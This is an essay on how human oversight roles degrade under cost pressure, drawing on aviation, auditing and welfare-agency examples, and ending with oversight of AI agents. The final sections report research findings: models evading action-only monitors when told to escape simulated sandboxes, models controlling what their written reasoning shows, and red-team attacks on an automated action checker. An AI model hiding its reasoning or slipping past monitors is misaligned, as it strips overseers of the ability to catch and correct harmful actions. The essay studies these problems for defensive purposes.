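A gradual decline is easy to overlook. Suppose the welfare agency's AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year. Reviewers catch 70% of these, so 300 get through. Rising quotas then lower the catch rate by four percentage points a year, so after five years it is 50% and 500 get through. If one in twenty of those affected appeals, appeals rise from 15 a year to 25. That is about two more each year, which a manager could put down to chance. Meanwhile the reviewers' corrections fall from 700 a year to 500, which is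 also what would happen if the AI system were improving.

### How organisations drift towards accidents

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an account of why safeguards decay when nothing goes wrong. He pictures people at work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. If they cross the first, the company fails financially; if they cross the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and if they cross the third, they risk an accident. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Together, these pressures move everyone towards the accident boundary without anyone intending it.

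Having several safeguards can hide this movement, because when one fails, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Whether a shortcut is safe therefore depends on what other people are doing, often in departments that the person taking it never sees. Rasmussen expects layers of protection to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the number of passengers and the timetable, made by people who couldn't see how their choices combined. The company's standing orders also required the captain to assume the ship was ready for sea unless someone reported a problem. Nobody did, because the crew member who should have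 closed the doors was asleep. A welfare office does much the same if it assumes its AI system is working unless a reviewer reports a problem.

Standards can also slip through what Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She described how NASA engineers gradually came to accept O-ring damage. More money and staff would relieve the pressures Rasmussen describes, but might not help here, because new staff could learn the lowered standard from their colleagues.

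Rasmussen and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, which can make drift look more inevitable than it is. An organisation that weakened a safeguard but then noticed and restored it would not appear in a study of accidents. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that the account is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift.

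Rasmussen also thought organisations could resist drift. Safety campaigns push people back from the boundary, but only while they last. A wider safety margin may not help, because people tend to adapt and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it, as nuclear operators do in a simulator.

### When the signature survives and the checking doesn't

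Oversight can degrade even while an organisation spends more on it. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how this happens in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. An auditor can't easily judge whether a university teaches well, so the auditor checks whether it has quality-control procedures and records of following them. Staff then put their effort into producing records. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure everyone without revealing much about the work. When an audit fails, people often respond by demanding more audits.

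This suggests a correction to the premise that organisations cut what shows no output. A reviewer's sign-offs are output that an employer can count, but the five minutes of reading before each one leave little trace. An employer under pressure is therefore likely to cut the reading and keep the sign-offs, as the mortgage lenders did with robo-signing.

Power's book is better at explaining how auditing spread than at measuring how many faults auditors miss. Some audits clearly do work. The Gujarat experiment made pollution audits much more honest by changing, among other things, who chose and paid the auditors. Auditing is more likely to become a ritual when the auditor depends on the organisation it checks.

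### Why employers spend too little on prevention

An employer may knowingly let oversight decline because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose the welfare agency could spend $200,000 a year to restore its old catch rate, preventing 200 wrong refusals annually. If each refusal costs a claimant $5,000, the spending prevents $1 million of harm. But if the agency compensates only the one in twenty who appeal, it saves $50,000 in compensation and ends up $150,000 worse off. Restoring the checks would pay for itself only if the agency bore at least a fifth of the harm.

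Voters may not correct this. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

Companies also tend to reward people who resolve crises more than those who prevent them, according to The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*. Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) describes how cutting time for maintenance or training raises output immediately but causes damage that appears later. Managers may conclude that the cut worked, and blame the staff when performance falls.

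Such cuts don't always end badly. *Making the Numbers?* (Repenning and Henderson, 2010) models a firm that cuts long-term investment to meet its earnings targets. A firm well above a critical level of capability can do this with few lasting effects, but below that level, the same cut can start an accelerating decline. Similarly, an office of experienced caseworkers might recover from a year of high quotas, while an office of novices might not, because their mistakes would create appeals, leaving even less time for training.

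### Who can hold a role up

Insurers, unions and regulators all have reasons to stop oversight from degrading. For example, an insurer that pays for accidents wants competent inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured.

But outside forces can weaken too. Rasmussen describes how competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralised both insurers and national authorities. An insurer that demanded better inspections risked losing the customer to one that didn't. Shipowners also had influence over the classification societies that set and check technical standards for ships.

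American air traffic controllers are probably the best counterexample to the claim that monitoring jobs must degrade. Their median pay was $148,080 in May 2025 (John, 2026, *'One of the highest-stress occupations'*), and only about 2% of applicants qualify and complete the training. Under a 1972 law, controllers can retire on a full pension at 50 after 20 years' service, and usually have to retire at 56. The job did not degrade even when controllers lost their union. In August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers, and no union represented controllers again until 1987.

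Two features of air traffic control seem to have protected the job. The FAA records an error if controllers let aircraft get closer than a minimum distance, so some serious mistakes get counted even when nobody is hurt. A shortage of controllers also causes delays. Brookings' *Air traffic controllers and why there aren't enough of them* explains that understaffed facilities are supposed to slow traffic to keep it safe, which gives airlines and passengers a reason to complain.

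Most overseers of AI lack this protection. If an agency cuts the number of people who can veto an AI system's decisions, the decisions go out just as fast. If every decision needs a signature, the cut causes a backlog, but the agency can clear it by raising each reviewer's quota. Reviewers can then keep up by reading less of each case, because no rule like the minimum distance between aircraft prevents it.

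### Where controllers' staffing has slipped

Air traffic controllers have kept their pay and training, but there are fewer of them relative to traffic. GAO counted 13,164 at the end of September 2025, about 6% fewer than in 2015. Flights rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. Government shutdowns and the pandemic interrupted hiring and training. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) reports that between 2013 and 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its staffing model called for.

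The shortage is also uneven. About 30% of facilities were more than 10% below their staffing targets, and another 30% were more than 10% above. Nineteen of the largest facilities, which handled 27% of commercial flights but accounted for 40% of delays, had fallen 15% below target.

Air traffic controllers' overtime rose from 1.7% of hours in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, according to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. The National Academies found heavy overtime even at well-staffed facilities, perhaps because managers schedule shifts inefficiently, so the rise isn't clear evidence of strain. Controllers also spent slightly less of each shift directing traffic than before, about 4 hours out of 8.

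AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan* (2026) reports that the FAA cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563 in 2026. With about 11,000 controllers in post, the lower target reduced the shortage from roughly 3,600 to 1,600 without adding any controllers. Most of the cut came from lowering the multiplier that allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target is proportional to this multiplier, lowering it accounts for about nine-tenths of the cut.

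The controllers' union, NATCA, says it had no part in setting the new target and disputes the model behind it, according to Flying. A year earlier, NATCA (2025) put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers. The National Academies preferred the FAA's traditional model to one the FAA had developed with the union, but could not test either against safety records. In 2014, researchers recommended that the FAA study how staffing affects safety risks, but it still hadn't done so. Even in this well-paid and closely watched job, nobody knows how much safety a given number of controllers provides.

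The FAA now wants controllers to direct traffic for at least 5 hours of each 8-hour shift. This would increase the work of the existing 11,000 controllers by a quarter, enough to meet the new target without hiring anyone. There may be room for the increase, since controllers spend another 2.3 hours of an average shift available but not directing traffic, but they would also have to concentrate for longer. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*, reports that an October pay rise came with time tracking, new scheduling guidelines and a transfer process that favours short-staffed facilities.

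The national shortage of air traffic controllers may already have made flying less safe. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and the NTSB named the workload of that combined position as one of several causes. That doesn't prove the shortage was to blame, because a supervisor can combine two positions even when enough controllers are on duty.

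Outside pressure is now reversing part of the decline. Congress told the FAA to hire as many controllers as it could train, and the FAA took on a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 financial year. But some will drop out, and the rest will need years of training. In September, more than 400 people who identified themselves as controllers said the system was at breaking point, according to *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026). People with complaints were more likely to come forward, so this doesn't show how most controllers feel.

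### Abolishing the flight engineer

Abolishing an oversight role is different from degrading it. Many early jet airliners had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As these systems became more automated, manufacturers designed aircraft for two pilots, and the pilots' unions objected. United Airlines flew its Boeing 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981, 13 years after it received the first one, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

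In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force after an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout (The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*). It had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new DC-9-80 and the next generation of airliners. The unions argued that a third person could share the work in an emergency and look out for other aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the pilots.

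McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf concluded in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981) that a crew of two was enough. They examined 230 accidents on U.S. airlines between 1971 and 1980, 74 of which involved the crew's performance.

| Accidents involving the crew's performance | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| Per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
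| Per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews did better by one measure and worse by the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The task force considered departures the more meaningful measure because most accidents happen near airports. The data didn't justify its conclusion that two-person crews were "at least as safe", because with only 74 accidents, a moderate difference in safety could easily have gone undetected.

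Some evidence did favour the third crew member. Two-person crews more often reported straying from their assigned altitude, although reporting was voluntary and the task force often had to infer the crew size. When three-person crews reported near collisions that they had noticed in time to act, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, compared with the 33% expected if all three were equally likely to see it first. The 37% figure doesn't show how often the two pilots alone would have missed the aircraft or seen it too late.

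Airlines abolished the third crew member's role in the cockpit, and flying still became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Collision warnings, better engines and better training all contributed, so the decline doesn't prove that the third person added nothing.

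The airlines removed the flight engineer's responsibility along with the job, after manufacturers had shown regulators that two pilots could handle the workload. They did not leave someone in the third seat with the title and no time to read the instruments. The Swedish hospitals similarly dropped many second readings of mammograms and measured the results. The welfare agency could also test whether some decisions need a human check, stop checking those that don't, and tell those claimants that no person reviewed their case.

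Abolishing one role can still degrade another, as happened to the operators of Uber's test cars. For this reason, the task force recommended better ways of measuring the pilots' workload, including tests with combinations of equipment failures.

### Signs that a role is degrading

Rasmussen warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An employer or inspector can look for five signs that an oversight role is degrading, but each can mislead.

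| Sign | What should cause concern | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers object much less often than before | Reviewers may have become better at recognising sound outputs |
| Seconds per case | Reviewers spend less time than a careful check needs | Some cases are simple, and a reviewer can leave a case open without reading it |
| Turnover | People leave before they learn how the system fails | People may stay because the job is comfortable and nobody expects them to object |
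| Seeded-error score | Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Reviewers may recognise the planted errors, or testers may make them easier |
| Reporting lines | The overseer answers to the manager responsible for output | An independent office may still depend on that manager for money |

Override rates are especially hard to interpret when faults are rare. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who catches 70% of faults and wrongly objects to 5% of sound outputs will override about 5.7% of decisions. If the AI system improves and only 0.5% are faulty, the rate barely changes, to 5.3%. A fall to around 2.6% would suggest that the reviewer had changed, but not whether they had improved. At the original 1% fault rate, a reviewer who wrongly objects to only 2% of sound outputs would override 2.7% of decisions if they caught 70% of the faults, and 2.5% if they caught only half. An auditor could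 tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors and counting how many each one catches.

Average review times can hide sensible work as well as careless work. The contractor with 400 cases a day has an average of 72 seconds for each. Spending 30 seconds on each of 380 cases would leave more than 14 minutes for each of the other 20. If the contractor could tell which 20 needed attention, this would be good oversight and might catch more faults than spending 72 seconds on every case. An inspector would need to see how review times varied and which cases got longer reviews.

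Seeded-error scores come closest to measuring detection directly. However, as with the airport tests, they can be compared over time only if the mix and number of planted errors stay the same. Someone outside the reviewers' department should choose the errors, because a manager whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to pick obvious ones.

Reporting lines are the easiest sign to check, but perhaps also the easiest to fake. NASA's reforms after Challenger changed the reporting lines but left the shuttle programme paying for most of its own safety staff. An inspector could learn more by asking who sets the overseer's budget and pay, and what happened to the last person who stopped the system. If nobody has ever stopped it, the inspector should ask whether anyone has tried.

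## Proposals for organising oversight differently

An inspector who finds that an oversight role has degraded must then decide what the employer should change. Researchers, governments and companies have proposed four main solutions, and their supporters disagree about what goes wrong.

| Proposal | What its supporters think goes wrong | What they would change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it a profession | Engineers lack standards, and employers can ignore their judgement | Licences, codes of conduct and discipline by peers | Fewer people can do the work, and they charge more |
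| Support the overseer | Overseeing AI wears down attention and skill | Screens, schedules, training and incentives | Slower work |
| Make institutions prove that oversight works | The rules rely on people who can't do what the rules expect | Evidence and public approval before launch | Testing and delay |
| Let machines check | People stop reading repeated requests | Automated checks, with a few people above them | Harm from whatever the checks miss |

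### Licensing the people who build AI

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma blames many of AI's harms on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would have to train, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules, and a tribunal of fellow professionals could end the career of anyone who failed to meet these requirements.

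Sharma's example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, some in under four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none fit for use on patients, though some hospitals were already using them. Under Sharma's rules, such errors would be malpractice.

The licence is also meant to help engineers resist pressure from their employers. A company can replace one engineer who refuses to rush a launch, but the refusal is harder to ignore if every qualified replacement would risk losing their licence by agreeing.

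Most overseers don't build AI systems, so the contractor with 400 cases a day would benefit only indirectly. The system might make fewer errors, or its engineers might refuse to supply a screen without an "overrule" button.

The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that AI engineering is ready for professional standards, because the field is young and its members don't agree on good practice. Sharma replies that forming a profession is how they would reach agreement. In 2013, the council that writes American engineering exams introduced a licensing exam for software engineers, but it dropped the exam in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Companies could hire programmers without the licence, so few programmers had a reason to get one. Sharma's licence would be compulsory, which avoids this problem but makes the quality of the exam much more important.

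Licensing can also protect people already in an occupation without improving their work. Rebecca Allensworth, who wrote *The Licensing Racket* (2025), told Marketplace that most licensing board members come from the profession and understand the work but not the effects of regulating it. Medical boards, for example, resisted remote consultations until the pandemic made that position hard to defend.

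The evidence on quality mostly supports Allensworth. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing rules for dentists had no better teeth, but dentists there charged more.

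However, these studies mainly compare stricter licensing with looser licensing. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when many had no formal training, and estimated that requiring a licence cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. A first licence that keeps out people with no training may therefore do more good than later increases in the requirements. Sharma argues that even critics of licensing accept it for expert services that customers can't judge for themselves, and AI engineering fits that description. But the board would have to base its exam on a technology that changes every few months.

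### Certifying the people who check it

The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) sets out a voluntary approach for people who assess AI systems for other organisations, much as accountants audit a company's books. The government plans to bring companies and professional bodies together to write a code of ethics and define the skills these assessors need, which could later lead to certification or a professional register. It has also set aside £11 million for new ways of testing AI.

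Assessors like these could test the people who review individual benefit claims, though they would not review claims themselves. An outside assessor could, for instance, choose which errors to plant in the contractor's queue.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals already awards a certificate in AI governance to anyone who passes a multiple-choice exam. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers one in AI auditing, but only to people who hold a recognised audit qualification. Both exams test knowledge rather than how many faults a candidate catches in realistic work. The operators at Three Mile Island had also done well in their exams before the accident there. An employer can treat such a certificate as evidence that someone knows the rules, but would need a practical test to find out whether they can oversee a system.

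### Helping overseers stay alert and skilled

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves an agent's steps all day does less of the work, loses track of what the agent is doing, and gradually stops reading the approval requests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could make AI systems worse. Developers train models partly on how people react to them, and a tired overseer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count each approval as a success, training will favour such plans, whether or not they intend it, and later overseers will have even less reason to look closely. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a potential loop and have not shown it happening in a real product.

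The evidence for lasting damage to overseers is also weaker than the slogan suggests. Much of it comes from students and other people who used AI to write or study, or from programmers who reported being bored. The colonoscopy studies, which followed professionals over time, gave mixed results.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect overseers to adapt as users of search engines did when they learned which results to trust. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users have adapted in one sense, by approving fewer steps and interrupting more often, but nobody knows whether they catch more harmful errors.

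The paper lists more than 20 remedies. It reports no tests of its own, but earlier researchers have tested several of the ideas in other settings:

| Remedy | In the welfare office | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | A caseworker records a decision, then sees the recommendation | Reduced overreliance in a laboratory experiment |
| Alternate assisted and unassisted work | Caseworkers decide some claims by hand | Improved detection in a flight simulation; long-term effect on skill unknown |
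| Plant known errors | Software adds faulty recommendations to the queue | Airports have long used a version; measures misses directly |
| Watch for falling review times | A manager sees approvals getting faster as cases get harder | Can suggest fatigue; no good test of whether acting on it catches more faults |
| Check whether the AI's style changes as reviewers tire | An analyst compares the wording of early and late recommendations | None; the paper introduces the idea |

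In the experiment on deciding first, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for companies that sell software on user satisfaction.

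Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) ran the flight simulation. Participants flew by hand while automation monitored the engines. Some took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle, and afterwards noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. A short spell of manual work can evidently restore attention, but the experiment did not test whether it also preserves a caseworker's judgement over several years.

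Deliberate friction takes time. Suppose an engineer receives 100 approval requests a day, and for each one the software makes them spend a minute explaining what evidence would change their mind. The explanations would take more than a fifth of an eight-hour day, and the engineer would probably start pasting in the same answer. Asking only about the five most consequential requests would take five minutes. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people see only the decisions that need judgement.

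Tracking reviewers' behaviour has a different drawback, because it is workplace surveillance. A manager could use the data to rank staff, and staff could learn to game the tracking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both risks and leave them for further research.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and to keep the reviewer's job separate from anyone who gains from an approval. These changes would probably help the contractor more than any redesign of the screen. The main difficulty is that they are voluntary, and an agency that bought its AI system to save money has little reason to make them.

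### Making agencies prove that oversight works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) proposes taking that choice away from the agency. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found two problems with them. The policies expect people to correct algorithms in ways that research suggests people mostly can't. They also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the human who has the final say.

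A Wisconsin case illustrates the second problem. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It did so partly because judges remained free to disagree with the scores. The court required written warnings about the software's limits, but it did not require evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

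In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't catch the system's errors.

Later research supports Green's doubts about combining people with algorithms. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gain it when the person was better. Most of the experiments were short, so they don't show what trained overseers with enough time could achieve.

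Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval.

Suppose the welfare agency takes 1,000 old claims for which a panel of experts has agreed on the right answer. Caseworkers alone decide 900 correctly, and the AI system alone decides 940 correctly. When the contractor reviews the system's decisions, spending 72 seconds on each, the total rises to 942. The contractor adds almost nothing, so the agency could not cite the contractor's review to defend the system. It could give reviewers more time and test again, or argue openly that the system is good enough without them.

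The same figures show a drawback of Green's proposal. The AI system makes 60 errors per 1,000 claims and the caseworkers make 100. If the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, six months of testing and public review would leave about 2,000 more people with a wrong decision than an immediate launch would. The delay is worthwhile if the test has a fair chance of exposing a system like Robodebt, but it will look wasteful whenever the system turns out to be sound.

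American federal agencies already have to do part of what Green asks. Rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 require them to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before they use it. But the agencies largely judge their own assessments, and the public doesn't get to approve them.

*Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies assume the same about politicians, and so limit their terms and powers. Laux adapts this approach into six principles for oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. In the welfare office, they might mean that reviewers give reasons, serve for fixed periods, decide difficult claims together, have no say over the budget, answer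 to an appeal tribunal, and publish their error rates.

Nobody has tested the six as a package, and some could backfire. Collective decisions, for example, depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each of three reviewers independently catches 40% of faults and wrongly objects to 5% of sound outputs:

| Rule for stopping an output | Faults caught | Sound outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer works alone | 40% | 5% |
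| Two of the three must object | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any one of the three can object | 78% | 14% |

A majority vote among three reviewers would catch fewer faults than one reviewer working alone, at three times the wages. Letting any of the three stop an output would catch nearly twice as many faults as one reviewer, but would raise almost three times as many false alarms.

On the podcast, Laux also criticised checklists. An employer can give an overseer two sheets of instructions about bias and errors, then tick a box to say they have been told what to do. To find out whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test what the overseer does with them. Laux would like researchers to test every oversight policy this way but accepts that it is slow and expensive.

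An agency might also pass the test once with rested reviewers and then raise their quota. Extending Laux's periodic mandates for overseers to the agency's approval could address this. The approval could expire after two years, or as soon as the agency changed the AI system or the number of cases per reviewer.

### Replacing approval with automated checks

Several technology companies now say that asking a person to approve each action an AI agent takes doesn't work. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, says people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and soon a poor one. He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

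Amazon instead limits what each agent can do. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which software narrows further for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs record which employee it was acting for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end". The Next Web adds that none of the safeguards is foolproof.

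IBM has described human-in-the-loop review as "liability laundering", but Amazon's approach could have the same fault. An engineer who launches 50 agents may be answerable for all of them without having time to read what any of them did. The engineer at least chooses which agents to launch, and so has more control than a reviewer who can only click "approve".

Amazon also has money at stake. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and customers will run fewer of them if a person has to approve every step. Amazon still uses human review in its own work. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of outages. This is compatible with its criticism of human-in-the-loop oversight, since a senior engineer who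 reviews a finished change makes one decision, while someone approving each step might make a hundred.

The best data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second AI system checks each action the coding agent wants to take, and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. To compare this with human approval, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's figures imply the following results:

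| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, which suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as the check. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim that repeated approval wears down attention.

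The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might do better. Anthropic also sells the product, and it did not report how often the check blocks safe commands, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those approved manually contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may partly be due to careful users preferring auto mode.

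People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety. Even so, a person who sees one plan and a few unusual actions is more likely to read them than someone who sees every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

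### Who checks the checking system

Automated checks work only while the checking system can tell what an agent is doing, and that is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

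UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that an AI agent's monitor is typically another leading AI model, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These results don't favour a return to human approval, because a person who reads the agent's reasoning would lose the same evidence.

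A company could add a third AI system to check the second, but systems with similar training may have similar blind spots. At some point, people have to decide which actions count as harmful, how many misses are acceptable, and whether the checking system meets that standard. These decisions require experts, because UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

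Overseers would learn little from reading a random sample of the actions the checking system allows. Suppose agents take a million actions a year, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the system blocks 89% of the dangerous ones. That leaves 110 dangerous actions among the almost one million it allows. Reading 10,000 allowed actions, at a minute each, would take one person more than four working weeks and turn up about one dangerous action. Overseers could instead plant 300 dangerous actions and count how many the system blocks, which would measure its catch rate to within about four percentage points.

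Outsiders can also look for failures that the developer hasn't thought of. Anthropic hired the evaluator Apollo Research to attack auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be lower. But the result applies to one version of the check, and it might not hold for a new model that is harder to monitor.

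The people who run these tests are overseers too, and their jobs can degrade in the same ways. A company needs only a few of them, so it can pay them well and give them time. But it can also cut the team from six to three without slowing any agent down. A fault that this team misses can affect everyone who relies on the checking system, whereas one that the contractor misses gives a single claimant the wrong decision.
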